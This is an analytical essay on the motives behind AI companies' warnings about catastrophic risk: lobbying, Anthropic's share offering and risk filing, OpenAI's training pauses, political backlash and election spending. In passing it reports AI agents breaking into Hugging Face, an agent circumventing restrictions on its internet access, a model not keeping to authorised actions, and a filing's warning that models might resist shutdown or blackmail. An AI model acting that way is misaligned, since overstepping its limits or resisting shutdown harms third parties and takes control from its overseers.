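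The fear about GPT-2 itself was exaggerated. OpenAI could also use the publicity, since it set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But it called the decision an experiment and looked for evidence. It then published findings that made its caution look excessive and released the model, which a company that only wanted a frightening reputation would have had little reason to do. People raised the same suspicion in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model.

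### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Many people suspected him of seeking rules that would protect OpenAI from competition, though he also asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

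The fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and federal pre-emption are more informative than testimony. The first two were California bills on frontier AI safety, and federal pre-emption would stop states from enforcing such laws.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal pre-emption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Asked the White House to relieve cooperating companies of state rules |
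| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| Google | Opposed it | Trade groups that it helps to fund opposed it | Asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier AI |
| Meta | Opposed it | Trade groups that it helps to fund opposed it | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to the Financial Times |

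Three of the four companies fought the rules that their industry's warnings had helped inspire. Both bills also spared small developers, through thresholds based on training cost or revenue. So the idea that AI companies in general spread alarm to get rules that crush start-ups fits the evidence poorly. OpenAI's behaviour fits the advertising explanation better, because calling for regulation in general makes a company look responsible and puts no burden on the company if it opposes the actual bills. OpenAI did call for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters, but a national law could also free it from stricter state ones.

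Anthropic is the exception, and critics have a more specific theory about it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei in January as saying that governments should start with laws that make every frontier developer disclose its safety practices. Anthropic already published much of this material, so it could comply more easily than its rivals. Karpf (2026) complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei favours only the regulation that gives his company an advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that adopted precautions because it thought them necessary would also want its competitors to adopt them.

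### Slowing down before a share offering

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old promise had helped the company's reputation, and it would have required nothing of the company until something triggered it. Dropping it suggests that Anthropic thought it might really have to pause and did not want to do so alone.

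Seven months later, Amodei asked everyone to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

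Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would halt training. Amodei also mentioned that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He had answered similar charges in November 2025, when CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quoted him as saying that some of the company's claims "just can be verified now" and that others depended on the future.

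Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the essay. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, joked that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk". Quartz had described an earlier Amodei essay, from January, as a positioning statement.

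The proposals suited Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* argues that slower progress would hardly reduce the company's revenue, because its models were already good enough for most business customers, and that it might gain if the makers of cheaper open-source models had to slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss how fast to improve their products, which regulators normally have good reason to forbid.

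Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay the share offering. He also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, he argues, whereas an evaluator who worked in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary would eventually apply for a job there. Both points are good, but proposals for everyone to slow down don't help much to distinguish belief from self-interest, because someone who really feared the technology and also feared losing to a less careful rival would propose the same thing.

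Anthropic also had reasons to fear a real slowdown, since it needed to grow quickly to meet its spending commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about 13 years of sales at that rate.

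Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings hurt the companies too much for the marketing theory to hold. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and the warnings gave politicians a reason to demand hearings and a halt to data centres just when the companies had to grow to justify their valuations. If this was marketing, he wrote, it was "a massive failure". He thought it could reduce enthusiasm for both companies' share offerings.

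On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, although it had probably not been ready to. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, pricing its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and selling about 980 million instead of 825 million. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds as $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

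So the warnings did not ruin the offering, and Kantrowitz overestimated that danger. The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. The successful sale also does not show that fear attracted the buyers, who could also see that revenue for the first nine months of the year had grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

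On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He named no test or outside judge to determine whether Anthropic had kept the promise. But the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they could not claim that other shareholders forced them to break it.

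### Warnings that lawyers write

Anthropic's public filing for the share sale, on 26 October, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. It also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section takes up 28% of the document's 335 pages. SpaceX, which also builds AI, devoted only 38 pages to risks in a filing of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

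Legal caution is a good explanation for the warnings in Anthropic's filing. Investors in the United States can sue a company that hid an important risk from them, but they have little ground to sue one that listed too many. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that disclosure would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. The filing is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, because a cautious lawyer would include a remote danger as readily as a likely one.

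Outside the filing, calling a product dangerous worsens a company's legal position. Coffee pointed out that product liability is a separate matter, and that someone harmed by a product has a stronger case if its maker knew it was dangerous. Advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. David Sacks spoke of the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". A lawyer trying to reduce that risk would not have advised Evan Hubinger to post his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

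The filing also lists public backlash and stricter regulation as threats to the business. Companies routinely include such statements, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic expects regulation to make it rich.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI gave up more in the summer of 2026 than any AI company had before. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused training and most other work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra,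 planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this cost. But a company can't earn anything from a model it doesn't release, and every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers. A company that called a model dangerous in order to sell it would defeat that purpose by shelving it.

The pauses don't prove that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, though. Any company whose software had broken into another company's computers would have stopped to find out why, if only because its lawyers advised it. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra as ordinary quality control.

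The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI had even disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it is better evidence that the companies had legal reasons to be careful than that their September warnings hurt them.

### An inverted moral panic

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) gives the fullest academic version of the fear-as-marketing argument. It starts from Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic and argues that AI reverses the usual pattern in two ways. Most of the alarm comes from executives, chief scientists and investors at the companies that make the product, and the target of the panic is an imaginary, all-powerful version of that product rather than a group of people.

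The next step in the argument concerns the word "AI", which Luccioni and LaCroix point out covers chatbots, climate models, data centres and machines that don't exist. When protesters attack "AI" as one thing with a will of its own, they adopt the picture companies use to impress investors. People then argue about whether this imaginary being will escape, and pay less attention to who owns the data, who gets the water and who loses a job. Strict licensing may also shut out small developers, depending on how governments design it.

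Critics who say AI companies gain by calling their products dangerous are persuasive about responsibility. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the discussion was about the agents' strange behaviour, although OpenAI had built them, run them and failed to contain them. Talk of "rogue AI" can make a company's security failure sound like nobody's fault.

The claim about who drives the panic is weaker. Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky are among the leading voices on the danger, and none of them works for these companies. Luccioni and LaCroix show that alarm can be useful to companies, but not that companies spread it for that reason. They treat promises of abundance and warnings of doom as two parts of one strategy, so it's hard to think of anything an executive could say that would count against their argument. They also describe protests against data centres and temporary bans on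 them in several places. Local complaints about electricity and water explain much of that opposition, but an industry that depends on new data centres has little to gain from making people more afraid of AI.

Other critics care more about how these warnings affect the public. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of criti-hype but thinks that AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure are serious risks. He complains that he can no longer tell whether a new alarm signals a catastrophe or a share offering.

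### Can employees speak freely?

If executives exaggerate the danger to sell their products, employees who can speak freely should be less alarmed than their bosses. But for years employees could not speak entirely freely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of departing employees who would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released people from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop enforcing such promises. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained them.

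Once employees could speak more openly, their best-known statements were more alarming than the companies' own. About 1,300 people at AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking the government to slow the companies down, and Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after backing Jacob Coxon. Coxon had accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, and it seems unlikely that a company would want that in the press weeks before a share offering. This makes it harder to argue that companies tolerate such criticism because it makes their products sound powerful.

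Kantrowitz notes that employees who speak out have their own incentives, such as podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Those incentives may explain why some employees go public, but not why 1,300 people, most of whom remained unknown to the public, would sign a letter against their employers' immediate interests. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated are also less likely to write about it, so the views published by employees aren't a representative sample of staff opinion.

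### Which explanations fit

Sincere belief explains more of these warnings than any other motive. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a private email to Elon Musk that May, later released in a lawsuit, he considered whether anyone could stop people from building it and concluded that almost certainly no one could. He had no AI to sell at the time. Belief also explains why some employees give the same warnings as their bosses, or more dire ones.

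The desire to avoid liability explains the filing and perhaps part of OpenAI's caution, but not the essays and interviews. The theory that companies want to crush small rivals conflicts with most of their lobbying. A narrower version, in which Anthropic prefers rules that hurt its large competitors and the makers of cheap copies more than they hurt Anthropic, fits the record fairly well. Advertising probably influences how and when companies present a danger, but it can't easily explain why they would shelve a product.

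These motives can coexist in the same person. An executive who believes that AI is dangerous may also find it easy to believe that his own company should be the one to build it, and that the best rules are the ones it already follows. Outsiders should examine his proposed remedies especially carefully, because his interests are most likely to have affected his judgement there.

Even a purely selfish motive would not make a warning false. Whether Amodei's botnet claim is right, and a swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027, depends on what the agents can do, not on his stake in Anthropic.

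## Who gains by dismissing the danger or by pointing to China instead?

Many people would lose money or influence if governments slowed AI down, and some of them give warnings of their own. In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruism for spreading them. A group with ties to AI investors had already paid to persuade Americans to worry about China instead. The four questions for testing warnings about AI apply equally to these claims.

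### The "Hoax Buster"

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay called for slower development, Trump published six posts about AI on his social network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. According to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026), he also described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The same day, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

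"Hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings know they are false, not just that they are mistaken, and Trump offered no evidence of that. In one post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it counts against a hoax, because people who invent a danger for profit would be unlikely to choose one that might bankrupt them.

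In a 21 September post reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), Trump also argued that the same people had once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. Climate scientists never said this. The twelve-year figure seems to come from a 2018 United Nations report, which found that emissions would have to fall by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C.

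Some of Trump's senior aides were much more worried than he was. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met other officials almost daily for months to discuss the risks. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Trump's posts dismissed the takeover of the world along with "all other things bad." For cyberattacks, that looks like threat deflation, because he told the public there was nothing to fear while his own Treasury secretary was looking for ways to protect the banks. Nothing in the reports suggests his aides also expected extinction.

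### Effective altruism as the enemy

The Pentagon joined in with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". One of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

A memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, so it was not official policy. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. It names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and mentions the fraudster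 Sam Bankman-Fried. It also lists views on abortion, veganism and the rights of digital minds that would annoy conservatives, without directly attributing them to Amodei.

Effective altruism began in 2009 with two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill (Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Amodei says he is not a member, although many of Anthropic's early employees and funders had ties to the movement. Those ties are a fair reason to examine his judgement. But OpenAI reported that its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and anyone's views on effective altruist causes such as shrimp welfare have no bearing on whether that happened.

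### Reasons and interests

Trump's officials give three reasons for resisting a slowdown: it would let China overtake the United States, AI will bring enormous economic growth, and the Justice Department can "rein things in" if necessary. None of these reasons depends on the warnings being a hoax, and people who take the danger seriously can accept all three to some extent.

A slowdown would also hurt the administration and its friends. Forlini notes the fear that it could cause a crash in a stock market that depends on AI shares, and congressional elections were due in November. Trump also had a personal stake. His financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

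David Sacks, the adviser who speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", runs a venture capital firm that owns part of SpaceX and many AI start-ups. When he became Trump's AI czar, government ethics officials made the firm sell some but not all of its AI holdings. Other officials later looked privately into whether he could profit by blocking regulation. He left that post in March 2026 and was no longer bound by some of the conflict-of-interest rules, but he still persuaded Trump to delay an order on government testing of new models, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that AI developers use, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also urged Trump to keep regulation light.

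These interests are at least as large as those of the people giving the warnings, and they prove just as little.

### Was the backlash coordinated?

Critics had called the warnings about AI an organised campaign, and Tyler Johnston soon made the same accusation against the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article for the newsletter Model Republic. He examined more than 10,000 posts on X, using keyword searches and AI tools to find dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the research institute METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

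All nine had been around for some time but became much more common right after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and several political groups that oppose AI regulation. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fears are hype.

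His method can show that people with a financial interest took part, but it can't show how much of the backlash they caused. He chose accounts because they were taking part, so his sample is weak evidence about critics in general. Suppose 2,000 accounts attacked the warnings and only 40 had industry ties. If those 40 posted the most, a search for the 60 busiest accounts would find all of them, and two-thirds of the sample would have industry ties, compared with 2% of all critics. The sudden rise isn't proof of coordination either, because more than 100 million views of a post saying that AI might kill everyone would provoke many people to disagree at once.

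Sorting posts with AI tools adds further errors, since a program can easily misclassify a joke or a quotation as an attack. Johnston also has a stake in the answer, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. Like The Stanford Review's evidence for a coordinated alarm, his evidence for a coordinated backlash shows that allies helped one another but not that there was a plan.

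### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending is better documented than posts. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and two networks of them fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state ones, and Public First wants stricter oversight. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit, published two days after the November election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

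| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

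Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is the same as the network its leaders support. OpenAI said it had given Leading the Future no money. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. That condition has a limited effect, because a group that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

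Leading the Future's win rate looks much better than Public First's, but it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group won all three of its first primaries in March, each in a safe Republican seat. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises a report by Wired, says most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The group spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

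The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, shows how safe seats distort a win rate. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. But a safe seat can still have a close primary, where a group can most easily change who goes to Congress. Sledge found that by late October the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections.

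The most expensive of those primaries was for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Leading the Future could claim a success, though its side had spent much less than Bores's supporters. Fortune (2026) puts the total spent for Bores at $19 million, which includes spending by other groups that supported him. Lasher told both companies that he would not take direction from either of them.

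Leading the Future also lost support because of its victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. Some of the winning candidates weren't reliable allies. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. But the network's donors mostly want to stop laws, which takes fewer allies in Congress than passing them.

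### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Trump's most serious argument is that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* reports that his earlier executive order against state AI laws likewise said companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

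Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This is a less direct measure of the American lead, but it is relevant because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Both estimates predate the systems that caused the alarm in September, so the gap may have changed.

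The effect of a slowdown depends on its length. Suppose the lead is seven months, only American companies slow down, and Chinese companies continue at the same speed.

| What American companies do | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pause for two weeks | About six and a half months |
| Work at half speed for six months | Four months |
| Pause for six months | One month |
| Pause for a year | China leads by five months |

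So the claim that "any slowdown" would give up the lead is wrong, but a long pause by the United States alone could do so. The table probably overstates the loss, because some Chinese developers learn from American research and train their models on the answers of American models, and they would have less to copy if the American developers slowed down. The chip limits and international agreements that Amodei proposed would also affect the size of the loss.

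Trump himself has been willing to risk some of the lead. In December 2025 he agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, provided that Washington vetted the buyers and took a quarter of the revenue. Someone who thought even a small loss of the lead would be disastrous would probably not accept that trade. Huang benefits from both light regulation at home and sales to China, since each brings Nvidia more customers.

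In a post that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints, Trump also said President Xi had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. But since 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to register them and pass a security assessment. The day before Trump's post, China's minister of state security warned that AI endangered the country's security. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as one of the threats, so officials in each country were pointing to the other's AI as a danger.

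Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, has used the fear of China more crudely. It paid for a social media campaign in which lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented Chinese technology as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* ("American nonprofit paid for social media campaign in support of AI"), which relays a report by Wired, translates a suggested script into Russian. In the script, the speaker says she has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeds it could get her personal data, her children's data and jobs that belong in America. This is threat inflation as plain as anything in the campaigns about extinction, because the script gives no odds and better Chinese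 AI would not by itself give China anyone's data.

Measuring the gap between countries also can't establish what counts as "winning". A few months' lead could matter a great deal if it let one country disable another's defences, but very little if AI spreads through the economy as electricity did. If people lose control of AI, it may not matter which country built it first.

### Would safety laws destroy start-ups and open models?

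Opponents of AI safety laws also make forecasts. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill would harm small companies, universities and developers of open models. Some investors warned that founders could go to prison.

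The final bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and very few start-ups spend that much on one model. Someone who adapted an existing model would have become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the work. Developers above those limits would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down. The prison warning was partly true of an earlier draft, which made it perjury to lie to the state about a safety plan, but lawmakers removed that provision.

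The objection about open models was better. A company that publishes a model can't recall it or stop other people from removing its safeguards. SB 1047 would have made the original developer take reasonable care that cheaply modified versions did not cause a catastrophe. For a company such as Meta, the safest response might have been to stop publishing its largest models. The bill would not have affected smaller open models, and developers would have had no duty to shut down copies outside their control.

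The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can check the forecasts about it directly. SB 53, the milder law that California passed a year later, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer of that size. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, still completed its record share offering ten months later. The offering shows that investors can tolerate some regulation of frontier AI, though it doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

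Other proposals would cost more. Steve Bannon and more than 50 other conservatives have asked Trump to require government approval of every powerful model before its release. Such a rule could badly hurt small developers if it had no size threshold or if officials were slow. People who predict that regulation will be ruinous therefore have to specify which proposal they mean, just as those who predict catastrophe have to specify a system and a date.

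### The best case for resisting

Delay can kill people too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear plants and burned more coal and gas instead. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year, many more than radiation from the accident had. A slowdown in AI could also lead to deaths if it postponed new medicines, and hardly anyone would notice, because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved.

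Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread fear of superintelligence, takes the harm from delay seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die without great advances in medicine. He would still allow a short pause near the end of development, when developers have the actual system to study.

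About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If delaying AI by a year postponed medicines that would prevent 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die. To save as many on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.0075 percentage points. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.75 points, which is a much harder test. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that a year's delay would lower the risk at all, especially if careful companies stopped and careless ones didn't. The possible loss of life from delay is a strong argument against a long halt but a weak one against reporting rules, which need not delay anything.

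Sceptics also have good reason to fear concentrated control. An agency with the power to deny a model a licence could favour its friends, demand political changes to a chatbot's answers or punish a company that criticised it. Such an agency could be run by an administration that called its opponents on AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". A strict worldwide limit on training would also require governments to monitor who owns advanced chips and how they use them.

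Private evaluators raise a similar problem. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR and similar groups as "ostensibly neutral experts" who are making themselves overseers of the technology. It compares them to the disinformation researchers it accuses of promoting censorship. Some of its evidence is irrelevant, such as the complaint that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders. But voters did not choose these evaluators and can't dismiss them, so any law that gives them power should also specify who appoints them, what they must publish and how a company can appeal.

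These arguments support narrow rules that courts can review and lawmakers can repeal, rather than Trump's alternative, in which the only guardrail is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His approach would leave the most important decisions about AI to one man.

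## Do the warnings change what the public believes?

Campaigners, companies and politicians all tried to change what Americans thought about AI in 2026. Polls that autumn found widespread fear but couldn't show what caused it. An experiment can measure a warning's effect by randomly choosing who reads it. A large enough difference between those who read it and those who didn't can then be attributed to the warning.

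### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

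One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing.

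| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised fear of a catastrophe slightly, by an average of 0.28 points. That is as if 28 people in every 100 moved up one point and the rest didn't change.

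The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would look real by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the 0.18 were clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in the impact of present harms, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance. The larger third study did not find the same fall, so it was probably due to chance.

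Hoes and Gilardi state flatly in their discussion that stories about extinction do not reduce concern about present harms, but when presenting the results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the study can't show what months of coverage do. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from reading anything about AI.

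In the autumn of 2026, David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats, reported that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after hearing the rival message about the risk from China. The result comes from a post quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Without figures for people who heard nothing about China, we can't tell how many minds that message changed.

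### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued in November 2025 that AI already causes deaths, because it puts people out of work, helps others spy on them, spreads falsehoods and concentrates power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her to support governing those harms first.

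Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the complaint into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
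   - It leads politicians to write laws about AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

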